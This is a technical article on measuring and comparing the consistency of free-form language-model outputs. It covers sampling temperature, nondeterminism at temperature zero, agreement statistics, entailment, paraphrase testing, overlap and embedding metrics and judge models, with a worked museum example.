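# Measuring, verifying and repairing the consistency of free-form AI outputs

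## Why agreement is easy to check for labels and hard for generated text

Output consistency is the degree to which an AI system's outputs agree when they should. People measure it by running one prompt several times, rewording a question, or putting the same question to two models, and then comparing the answers. If the system picks from a fixed list of labels, a program can compare the answers by checking whether the labels are identical. If the system writes prose, code or explanations (free-form output), someone first has to decide when two outputs are equivalent, meaning that they count as the same answer for the purpose at hand. Comparing the words is not enough, because two essays can be equivalent while sharing few words, and two sentences that differ by one word can contradict each other.

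This matters wherever people act on such outputs or have to defend them later. For example, software might check whether a medical device's documents meet a regulation. If its verdicts vary from run to run, a new verdict after someone edits a document may reflect either the edit or ordinary variation. Suzuki points out in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) that nobody can tell which without repeated runs.

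### Classifiers, generative models and sampling

A classifier assigns each input one label from a fixed set, such as "spam" or "not spam". The labels are mutually exclusive. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) contrasts classifiers with text generators using the example of an image in class 17, which is not also in class 29. A generative language model has no such list of outputs. It builds text from tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. The process then repeats with that token added to the text. A complete output drawn this way is called a sample. Two samples for the same prompt can differ from the first word onward.

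A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score y_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σ_j exp(y_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2. At T = 0 the formula breaks down, and by convention the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

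Models often give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory makes them repeat themselves exactly. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which engineers asked an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which affects how it rounds them. When the engineers made the arithmetic independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

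Most users of commercial models lack that option, and many cannot set the temperature either. Of the fourteen commercial deployments that Suzuki tested in October 2026, eight rejected temperature 0 and four accepted the setting but, according to the provider's documentation, ignored it. The setting also has no effect on DeepSeek's reasoning model, according to DeepSeek documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026). Even a server that always returns the same text for the same prompt solves only the narrowest case, since a reworded question or a second model will still produce different text.

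The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, so it shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gives each token in a 20-token sentence a probability of 0.9, that exact sentence has a probability of about 0.12. A low probability may therefore mean only that the sentence is long. Researchers often average the log-probability over the tokens to offset this, but Kuhn and colleagues note that doing so amounts to assuming that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones.

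### Agreement between labels

Suppose two versions of a classifier each sort ten emails to a museum into questions (Q) and complaints (C).

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | C | C |
| Second version | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | Q | C | Q | C |

They match on eight emails, so the raw match rate is 0.8. Most of the emails are questions, though, and two classifiers that handed out labels blindly at these rates would match often too. Each version uses Q for 80% of emails. By chance both would choose Q with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would choose C with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which makes 0.68 in all. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses how much of the remaining room for agreement the two versions have filled:

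κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.8 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. If each version had split its labels evenly, the same eight matches would have given a chance agreement of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.6.

The correction matters most for a model that always picks the same option. Its raw match rate is 100%, which Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2026) call misleading in *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation*. Kappa is then zero divided by zero, and they set it to 0. But kappa assumes that chance agreement comes from blind guessing at fixed rates, and classifiers don't really work that way. It is safer to report kappa alongside the raw match rate than to report kappa alone.

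Agreement among more than two runs can be measured in several ways. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) takes five outputs per item and reports the share of the ten possible pairs that agree. *LUMOS* (2026) reports the share of runs that gave the most common answer. If five runs split three to two, the first method gives 0.4 (three agreeing pairs in the larger group and one in the smaller) and the second gives 0.6, so a consistency figure means little without its definition.

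All of these calculations require deciding whether each pair of answers matches. This is trivial when the answer is a single letter from a multiple-choice question, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes. The same requirement limits self-consistency voting, which samples several answers and returns the most frequent one. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) confines the method to problems with a fixed set of answers.

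### Five answers about a museum

Now suppose that someone asks a model "When and why did the museum's east wing close?" and draws five samples. The museum is invented.

- (A) It closed in March because of flood damage.
- (B) Flooding forced the closure in March.
- (C) It closed in March because of flood damage, and about 200 works were moved.
- (D) It closed in May because of flood damage.
- (E) The wing has not closed.

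Under exact matching, none of the ten pairs of answers matches, so the match rate is 0, the same as for five answers with nothing in common. Counting shared words is no better. A and D share seven of their eight words but give different months. A and B give the same month and cause, but the only words they share are "in" and "March".

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the difficulty with generated text is deciding whether two answers match. Resck and colleagues put chance agreement at about 0.25 with four options and at most 0.006 with open answers, so there is little to correct when answers are open.

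A and B show the simplest failure, two wordings of one answer. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate its effect on probabilities with a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The first two answers mean the same thing, so Paris has a probability of 0.9, but comparing strings gives no answer more than 0.5. In real data, the wording can vary far more than the answer. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o, now an old model, ten times at temperature 0 on a multiple-choice task about humorous edits of band and film names. The model chose the same option in all ten runs for 95.2% of the questions, but there was no question for which the full text was the same in all ten.

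Some differences in the text, however, are changes in substance as well as wording. Suzuki sent each deployment 70 prompts five times in a day, asking for a label, a reason and quoted evidence. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, accessed through the company's own interface, the full output varied on all 70 prompts and the label on 11. The model cited different passages of the source documents on 23 prompts, and comparing labels alone would have missed most of these changes.

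Some questions also have several acceptable answers that are not equivalent. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree. "Oak" and "maple" are both right, so a mismatch between them doesn't indicate an error. The study limited replies to one word so that exact matching would work, but restricting free text to labels can change the answers. The limit hardly mattered for trees, where 94% of replies were "oak" with it and 95% led with "oak" without it. For painters, the most common one-word reply was Picasso, at 59%, but when the models could write freely, the most common first choice was Vincent van Gogh.

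Finally, answers can agree in part. C repeats A and adds a detail. D gives the same cause as A but a different date. Researchers handle such cases with entailment, a concept from logic and linguistics. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. C entails A, but A does not entail C, since the wing could have closed without anyone moving any works. Entailment in both directions is a common test of equivalence. Kuhn and colleagues apply it to each answer together with its question, because "Paris." by itself asserts nothing. A and B pass, on an ordinary reading. A and C fail, although both give the same answer to the question. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) criticizes the test because it is all or nothing, and correct additional information is enough to make an answer fail it.

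Automatic entailment classifiers return one of three verdicts: entailment, contradiction (if one text is true, the other is false) or neutral. E contradicts the other four, since it denies that there was a closure to explain. According to *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026), the neutral verdict covers both pairs of sentences on unrelated topics and pairs in which the second sentence is merely more specific. A followed by C would therefore get the same verdict as A followed by a sentence about the weather.

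Whether C counts as the same answer as A depends on what the answer is for. A visitor planning a trip can treat them as the same, but an insurer asking what the flood did to the collection cannot. *Calibrated?* (2026) sorts free-text answers to medical questions into groups and acknowledges that several groupings can be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction. For example, two answers that recommend different drugs of the same class match when grouped by class but not when grouped by drug.

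### Why "similar enough" is not equivalence

Asking whether two answers are close enough, rather than the same, can lose transitivity, which grouping depends on. Only an equivalence relation divides a set of answers into groups with no overlaps. Such a relation is reflexive (everything is equivalent to itself), symmetric (if X is equivalent to Y, then Y is to X) and transitive (if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is to Z). "True in exactly the same circumstances" qualifies, and *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) gives the short proof: if X is true exactly when Y is, and Y exactly when Z is, then X is true exactly when Z is.

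Closeness isn't transitive. Suppose three answers date the closure to 1, 5 and 9 March, and dates within five days of each other count as the same. The first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are eight days apart. If a program groups answers by comparing each new one with the first member of every existing group, starting from 5 March puts all three in one group, while starting from 1 March leaves 9 March in a group of its own. The number of different answers it counts depends on the order in which it reads them.

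Software makes comparisons of this kind all the time because checking every pair is slow. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares each new answer with one representative of each group and acknowledges that this assumes transitivity. Experiments can measure how much harm the assumption does. *Functional Entropy* (2026) grouped samples of generated code in ten random orders and recomputed the scores each time. The correlation between the scores from any two orderings stayed above 0.82 in every setting and above 0.94 in most, so the order mattered little in this case.

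Many judgements of how close two texts are rely on embeddings and cosine similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers representing a text, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness, depends on the angle between two such lists. It can reflect style rather than content. In a pilot for *The One-Word Census*, an embedding-based measure ranked the model ERNIE 4.5 as the clearest outlier in content, but the distance came from its long-windedness and formatting. When limited to one word, ERNIE 4.5 gave more conventional answers than most models.

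The other tool is a judge model, a language model used to compare or grade outputs, for instance by deciding whether two answers "give the same answer to the question". It can err by putting equivalent answers in different groups or different answers in the same group. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found such grouping about 94% accurate on short factual questions, but this is little evidence of how accurate it is on essays. A judge's verdicts may also fail to be transitive, even when the relation it is judging is transitive. For example, it may match A with B and B with C, but not A with C.

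### Consistency and correctness

None of these comparisons tests whether the answers are true. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers a factual question with "Marrakesh" in English and "Marrakesch" in German. The answers are consistent because they name the same city, but both are wrong, since the correct answer is Rabat.

A model can also be correct but inconsistent, as when it is asked to name a tree and says "oak" on Monday and "maple" on Tuesday. Even on questions with one right answer, accuracy scores can hide inconsistency. Resck and colleagues imagine a model that scores 60% in each of two languages but fails on entirely different questions in each. On 80% of the questions, one language would give the right answer and the other a wrong one, even though the two scores are equal.

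In the museum example, suppose the wing closed in May. A, B and C wrongly give March and only D is right, so a majority vote returns March.

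## Deciding which outputs should agree and collecting them

The five museum answers all came from one model and one wording of the question. More samples drawn the same way would probably give March again, because the model gives that answer most often. A reworded question or a second model might give May. Before comparing outputs, a tester therefore has to choose what to change between runs, and the change must not alter the right answer.

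### What to vary

The simplest test is to repeat a prompt unchanged. Any disagreement comes from random token sampling or from the server, so the test shows how much a user's answer depends on chance. It can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

Paraphrasing a prompt shows whether the answer depends on the wording, and translating it shows whether the model can use the same knowledge in both languages. But some answers should change with the language. For example, someone who asks in German which number to call for an ambulance probably lives in a different country from someone who asks in English.

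Reordering the material in a prompt exposes position effects. If a model tends to pick whichever option comes first in a multiple-choice question, reversing the list will change its answer. A tester can also shuffle supplied documents, unless their order carries meaning, as it does in an email thread.

Asking a second model exposes gaps and quirks that only one model has. A disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, and two models that learned the same mistake will agree on it.

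Chance variation can look like one of these effects. At any temperature above 0, the answers to two paraphrases may differ only because they are separate draws. Running each wording several times separates this variation from the effect of rewording. If 80% of answer pairs agree within a wording and 60% agree across wordings, the rewording accounts for the 20-point difference.

### Paraphrase tests on generated text

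Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, extended paraphrase testing from short answers to generated text. They started from a measure that Elazar and colleagues had defined in 2021, the share of answer pairs that are identical, and replaced identity with a function f that scores agreement in meaning. For n prompts that ask the same thing, with answers y_1 to y_n,

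consistency = (1 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} f(y_i, y_j).

The sum runs over ordered pairs because f may depend on the order of the two answers. Suppose f is 1 when the first answer entails the second and 0 otherwise. Among the museum answers, A and B entail each other and C entails both, so f is 1 for 4 of the 20 ordered pairs and the consistency is 0.2. Requiring entailment in both directions lowers it to 0.1. A tester who counts A, B and C as the same answer gets 0.3.

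Raj and colleagues tested consistency on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. They used three paraphrase generators to produce 8,956 rewordings. They ranked these with a paraphrase classifier, kept the best six per question and then removed bad ones by hand, which left 3,962. The models they tested, GPT-3 and the OPT family, are weak by current standards, so the method matters more now than the scores.

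Three volunteers also judged 903 pairs of answers. On the answers of one OPT model, scores based on entailment correlated at 0.70 with the human judgements, compared with 0.32 for scores based on shared words. BERTScore, which compares embeddings, correlated at 0.54, but it gave every model between 86 and 92 out of 100, so it barely distinguished between them. The human consistency judgements had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.10). The same OPT model's entailment score fell from 27% with greedy decoding (temperature 0) to 7% with random sampling.

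A follow-up paper, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), generalized the formula so that f can compare each answer with all the others at once. This allows measures such as semantic entropy, which reflects how widely the answers spread over groups with the same meaning. This time a language model wrote the paraphrases, following one of four rules: use synonyms, change word forms, restructure the sentence or change the conjunctions. The researchers also kept the question fixed and varied the temperature. For all eight models, answers were less consistent across wordings than across temperatures. The most consistent model, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, scored 54% across wordings and 82% across temperatures. However, the answers to the reworded questions were also randomly sampled, so the lower score reflects both wording and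 chance.

A paraphrase can change a question's meaning. The example that Raj and colleagues gave the model for changing conjunctions turns "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" into "Although you were busy, did you still want to go to the store?" The paraphrase assumes the person was busy instead of asking, so the answers may properly differ. It is worth reading a sample of the paraphrases before attributing inconsistent answers to the model.

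### When disagreement is legitimate

Some prompts have no single answer that outputs should agree on. If someone asks for a sonnet about rain, different poems are welcome, and a tester can check only what every output should have in common, such as fourteen lines. The same applies to coding requests that leave some behaviour open.

Questions of fact can also be ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example from AmbigQA, a dataset whose creators found that over half of natural queries were ambiguous. A model asked what it is called when you mix up the letters of a word may answer "anagram" or "dyslexia", and both are valid.

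Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or task, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) points out that a model that has learned the answer can still give several valid responses. Disagreement between samples can therefore reflect both kinds of uncertainty. Staliūnaitė and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Tomov and colleagues that consistency-based scores are guaranteed to track epistemic uncertainty only when there is no aleatoric uncertainty. Tomov and colleagues also found that such scores performed little better than chance on ambiguous questions.

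One remedy is to estimate ambiguity separately. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to do this and fed its output to a program that predicts errors. For "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?", where 256 and 21 are both defensible, a predictor using semantic entropy alone put the chance of error at 74%. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered it to about zero. But the classifier gave the Pac-Man question an ambiguity score of 0.53, only slightly higher than the 0.44 it gave a question about the number of lines in a sonnet. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random ambiguous question above a random clear one, was about 0.7 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on a second trivia dataset, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

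Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, instead simulate what would happen if the user clarified the question. Given "Who won the race?", a language model writes several more specific versions, and several models answer each one. The total uncertainty then splits into three terms:

H(q) = E[H(q_zθ)] + E[KL(q_zθ ‖ q_θ)] + E[KL(q_θ ‖ q)].

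q_zθ is the distribution of model θ's answers to clarified question z, q_θ is the average of q_zθ over the clarifications, and q is the average of q_θ over the models. H is entropy, which is zero when one answer has all the probability. KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and E is an average.

Suppose that the museum's wing closed twice, in March and in May, and that answers to the original question are split evenly between the two months, which gives an entropy of one bit. If every model answers March when asked about the first closure and May when asked about the second, the whole bit is in the middle term, and asking the user which closure they meant would remove it. If every model's answers are still split evenly after the clarification, the bit is in the first term, and Vashurin and colleagues recommend withholding an answer. If one model always answers March and another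 always answers May, the bit is in the last term, and the remedy is a better model.

In their tests, the middle term detected passages with key information removed with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79. Total uncertainty without clarifications reached 0.73 to 0.78, so adding them helped little. On AmbigQA the gain was larger, from about 0.5 to between 0.60 and 0.67, but that still leaves many mistakes. For a modestly sized test set, having people read the questions and rewrite the ambiguous ones is probably more reliable.

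### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

As the Feynman test showed, rounding that depends on batch size can change the text even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines gives an extreme example of how the order of additions affects a result, in which a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0 but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1. In a language model, the order usually changes a token's score only slightly, which matters only when the two best tokens are nearly tied. But once the software picks a different token, everything after it may change too.

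In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran sequences through a small Qwen model alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps (0.19%), always where the two best scores were within 0.05 of each other. At that rate, if the steps were independent, a 300-token answer would have about a 43% chance of at least one change. When they had a model answer school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the outputs differed somewhere between the two conditions.

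A quick check can miss the effects of batching, because they may appear only in some batches or at some sequence lengths. In an experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt gave the same text alone and in three of four batches, but in the other, a batch of eight, the text diverged at token 58. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a model for which batching had no effect on sequences of 512 tokens, while at 384 tokens, batches of 8 or 16 shifted the gap between the top two scores at about 54% of steps.

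The final answer can change along with the wording. Chejarla (2026), in *Anchor and Check*, repeated greedy calls to eight models on a commercial service and got a different final answer on 7.7% of items, with a range of 2.4% to 12.3% across models.

People who run their own models can remove this variation, usually at some cost in speed:

- One way is the batch-independent arithmetic that Thinking Machines tested, which lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.
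- Serving one request at a time also works. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), a study of clinical AI agents, greedy outputs were exactly reproducible this way. With other traffic on the server, 4 of 12 test conditions gave more than one output in 20 calls.
- More precise arithmetic helps. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens in 32,640 steps with 32-bit numbers, against 45 and 320 with two common 16-bit formats, but 32-bit arithmetic needs roughly twice the memory and computation.

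They also fine-tuned a model to widen the gap between its top two tokens, but this reduced the share of differing outputs only from 53.8% to 38.1% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Customers of a hosted service usually have none of these options, but they should at least record the date and model version, since providers may replace the model behind a name without notice, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns.

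Removing the variation makes the server return the same answer every time, but it doesn't increase the model's confidence in that answer. Another answer may have been almost as probable. The clinical study ran its agents at temperatures of 0.05 and 0.7 because repeated runs at 0 would have produced no variation to measure.

### How many samples, and at what temperature

A test of what users will experience should use the temperature they get. Tests that look for signs of uncertainty usually use a higher one. Staliūnaitė and colleagues drew ten samples at 1.0, and Chejarla drew ten at 0.8. Going much higher is unwise. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) had to raise the temperature to about 1.9 to match the variety of a model's training data, and the quality of the text suffered. More randomness in the words also doesn't guarantee more variety in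 meaning. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), some model families showed unexpectedly little variety between runs even at temperature 2.

According to earlier work discussed in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), sampling at several temperatures can help find one good answer among many. But it is a poor way to measure consistency, because the resulting agreement rate doesn't describe any setting that people use.

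The number of samples determines how far to trust the rate. Ten samples give 45 pairs, but each sample appears in nine of them, so one unusual answer affects nine comparisons at once. Suppose a model's answers fall into groups with probabilities p_k, and every comparison is correct. The true agreement rate is a = Σ p_k², and the share of agreeing pairs among n independent samples has variance

[4(n − 2)(Σ p_k³ − a²) + 2a(1 − a)] / (n(n − 1)).

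If a model answers March with probability 0.8 and May with probability 0.2, its true agreement rate is 0.68. With ten samples, the standard error is 0.16, but treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.07. The 45 pairs carry about as much information as nine independent ones. The model would give ten identical answers, and so get a perfect score, about 11% of the time, and it would score below 0.5 about 12% of the time. Using five samples raises the standard error to 0.24, while using forty lowers it to 0.08.

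A model that gives the same answer ten times may still have a substantial chance of giving a different one. An alternative answer with a probability of 0.26 would fail to appear in ten draws about 5% of the time. Ruling out any alternative with a probability above 0.05, with the same confidence, takes 59 identical draws.

An average over many questions is more precise than the result for a single question, because the errors on individual questions partly cancel. The questions are the independent units, not the pairs or the samples. Chejarla therefore calculates margins of error by repeatedly redrawing whole questions at random and recomputing the result.

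### More samples or different ones

With a fixed number of calls, a tester can repeat one prompt or use some of the calls on other prompts or models. Chejarla compared these options in November 2026, using eight open-weight models and 6,000 questions in mathematics, multiple choice and trivia. Each model gave a greedy answer, the "anchor". The checks were either more samples from the same model at temperature 0.8, its greedy answer to an alternate prompt, or a greedy answer from a similarly sized model of another family. The score was the number of checks that matched the anchor, with the model's stated confidence breaking ties. AUROC is the chance that a correct anchor scores higher than a wrong one.

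| Total calls | Checks added to the anchor | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | One sample from the same model | 0.756 |
| 2 | One answer from another model | 0.820 |
| 3 | Two samples from the same model | 0.788 |
| 3 | Alternate prompt and another model | 0.852 |
| 5 | Four samples from the same model | 0.814 |
| 10 | Nine samples from the same model | 0.836 |

Checking an answer once with an alternate prompt and once with another model did better than nine repeats with the same prompt and model. The scoring rule mattered much less, as semantic entropy over the same three answers reached 0.846. The two different checks probably did better because they repeat mistakes less often. When the anchor answer was wrong, another sample from the same model gave the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the task, compared with 27% to 55% for the alternate prompt and 19% to 44% for the other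 model. The result also held on a seventh task that Chejarla added after settling the design.

Checking with a different model raises more false alarms, however, than sampling the same model again. When the anchor was right, the other model agreed with it on 67% to 97% of items, compared with 83% to 98% for another sample from the same model. A second model much weaker than the first also adds little. The alternate prompts changed more than the wording of the questions. They reversed the order of multiple-choice options and asked for equations first in mathematics problems, which lowered accuracy on one set from 94.6% to 89.9%. All the questions had short answers that a program could compare, so the figures may not apply to essays or reports.

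Accepting an answer only when all three calls agreed let through 70% of the items, with an error rate of 5.4%, compared with 23.6% across all items. It still let through 16% of the errors, because in those cases all three calls gave the same wrong answer.

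## Measuring the distance between two answers

Chejarla's program could compare trivia answers by checking whether they matched, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. That works for a short answer like "March" but not for an answer written as a full sentence. Longer answers need a measure of semantic distance, a number for how much two texts differ in meaning rather than wording. Most measures in use are similarity scores, usually between 0 and 1, which can be subtracted from 1 to give a distance. They work by counting shared words, comparing embeddings, testing entailment in both directions or using a judge model.

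### Word overlap

The simplest score, F1, combines the share of the first answer's words that appear in the second with the share of the second's that appear in the first. It reduces to

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in x + words in y).

In the museum example, A ("It closed in March because of flood damage") and D (the same sentence with "May") have eight words each and share seven. Their F1 is 14/16 = 0.88, even though they give different months. A and B ("Flooding forced the closure in March") agree but share only "in" and "March", so their F1 is 4/14 = 0.29. Any cutoff low enough to match A with B also matches A with D.

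BLEU, which comes from machine translation, and ROUGE, which comes from summarization, also count n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. BLEU scores a candidate text against a reference:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4).

Here p_n is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. BP is a penalty for short candidates, which would otherwise score well with only a few words. It equals 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference, and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the number of words in the reference and c the number in the candidate. For D against A the four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5. Their product is 1/16, so BLEU is 0.5. B has no three-word sequence in common with A, so p₃ is zero and therefore BLEU is too, although some software substitutes a small positive number.

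ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. "Because of flood damage, it closed in March" has the same eight words as A, so its F1 is 1. Its ROUGE-L is 0.5 because the longest such series has four words.

The table also includes C, which repeats A and adds that about 200 works were moved. The ROUGE-2 column gives F1 scores, and the BLEU scores use A as the reference.

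| Pair | Same month and cause? | F1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU | Entailment both ways? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0 | Yes |
| A and C | Yes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51 | No |
| A and D | No | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.50 | No |

These scores take almost no compute and are the same on every run. They don't account for synonyms, and they give a month no more weight than the word "of". They suit short answers much better than sentences. For example, once a program has reduced A and D to "March" and "May", their F1 is 0. These scores are also a sensible choice when the exact wording matters, as with a quotation or a standard contract clause.

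Researchers have nonetheless used them to grade sentences. Kuhn and colleagues counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L against a reference answer was above 0.3, according to *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025). With A as the reference, that rule would accept D, which scores 0.88, and reject B, which scores 0.29.

Word matching can miss far more matches than it falsely reports. *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services* (2026) compares word matching with a judge model for checking whether artificial social-service notes conveyed particular facts, using the same 17,722 pairs of note and fact. For concrete facts, word matching found 68.7% and the judge found 91.7%. The two methods disagreed on 4,779 pairs overall, and only 193 of those were word matches that the judge rejected. However, nobody labelled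 the pairs by hand, so some of the gap may come from a lenient judge.

### Embeddings

For two embeddings u and v, treated as vectors, cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = Σ u_i v_i / (√Σ u_i² × √Σ v_i²).

The cosine similarity between two answers' embedding vectors is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding model processes each answer only once, so ten answers take ten runs of a small model, and the 45 pairwise comparisons are then simple arithmetic. This makes embeddings the practical choice for very large collections.

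BERTScore keeps a separate vector for every token and pairs each token with its closest counterpart in the other text:

R = (1/|x|) Σ_i max_j cos(x_i, y_j), P = (1/|y|) Σ_j max_i cos(x_i, y_j), F = 2PR / (P + R).

The vectors reflect context, so "flooding" in B can count as a near match for "flood" in A. But one wrong word hardly changes the average. If the other seven words of A and D matched perfectly and "March" and "May" had a cosine of only 0.5, the score would still be 7.5/8 = 0.94. The actual cosine would probably be higher, because the two months appear in similar sentences.

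The scale also differs between embedding models, so a cutoff that works for one may be useless for another. McCabe and colleagues found that results can depend heavily on the cutoff. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions with several right answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and a person sorted the answers into groups. A program then grouped the same answers by joining those within a set cosine distance of each other. On questions that drew more than one answer, the program agreed with the person on 82% of answer pairs at a cutoff of 0.05, but only 66% at 0.15. An entailment model reached 85% and a judge model 84%, so embeddings came close only with the right cutoff.

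Embeddings are good for finding answers on the same subject, or for a first pass that reduces the number of pairs a slower method has to compare. They are a poor choice when a date, a number or a "not" decides whether two answers agree.

### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, reads two texts in order and gives a probability to each of its three verdicts. The program runs it once in each direction and treats the answers as equivalent if

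min(P(x entails y), P(y entails x)) > τ,

where τ is a threshold, often 0.5.

C entails A, but A does not entail C, because C adds the moved works. If a model gave 0.98 for the first direction and 0.05 for the second, the minimum would be 0.05 and the pair would fail.

Accepting entailment in either direction would match A with C, but it can also group answers that contradict each other. The answer "It closed in March because of flood damage, and no works were moved" also entails A, so the looser rule would match it with A even though it contradicts C. A program that grouped answers by comparing each with A would then put this answer in the same group as C.

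Ten answers require 90 runs, since each of the 45 pairs needs two. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) that this still takes much less compute than generating the answers, because entailment models are small and can process pairs in batches. But Chejarla had 297,463 pairs to compare and used a smaller entailment model because the one earlier researchers had used was too slow.

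The entailment test ignores how important a difference is, so it suits answers of roughly one sentence in which every stated fact matters. *HEDGE* (Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen, 2025) compared it with embeddings on text answers to questions about medical images, grouping the answers by each method and using the groups to predict which answers were wrong. Embeddings often did better on the answers as generated, while entailment did better on sentence-length answers and with one of the three models. Choosing a method from such a comparison without trying both on one's own outputs would be unwise.

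### Judge models

A judge model can apply a rule that the tester writes in plain language, which makes its definition of equivalence easier to change than that of any other measure. For the museum, a visitor's rule might be "same month and same cause; ignore other details", which matches A with C. An insurer's rule could add "and the same account of what happened to the collection", which separates them.

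The usual prompt contains the question, both answers and the rule, and asks for a yes or no. A judge can also replace an entailment model. McCabe and colleagues' prompt asks whether one answer "semantically" entails the other and allows only the three standard verdicts. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* gives its judge one answer at a time, with short labels for the groups so far, and the judge either picks a label or writes a new one. Ten answers then take 10 calls, compared with 45 for comparing every pair, but the result may depend on the order of the answers. The prompt also tells the judge not to recompute or verify the answer, which helps keep agreement separate from correctness.

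Judges are the most expensive option, and their verdicts can change between runs or when the provider updates the model. The verdicts can also depend on which answer comes first. A tester can run the judge in both orders, which doubles the price, and send the pair to a person if the verdicts differ. A judge may also miss a small discrepancy in long answers, and any explanation it gives doesn't guarantee that it compared the right passages.

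Even so, a judge is probably the best default for varied answers of a paragraph or more, or whenever the rule takes a sentence to state. Ordinary code is better for tasks such as comparing two dates, and programs are easier to compare by running them.

### Distances between images

Image comparisons have the same problem at the level of pixels. Mean squared error averages the squared differences between corresponding pixels:

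MSE = (1/N) Σ (x_i − y_i)².

Pixel-by-pixel error is useful for checking whether a repeated run reproduced an image exactly. But if an image consists of black and white vertical stripes one pixel wide, moving them sideways by one pixel gives the largest possible error, although a viewer would notice nothing. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, which is closer to what people see but still depends on the two images lining up. LPIPS passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, using weights fitted to human judgements of similarity.

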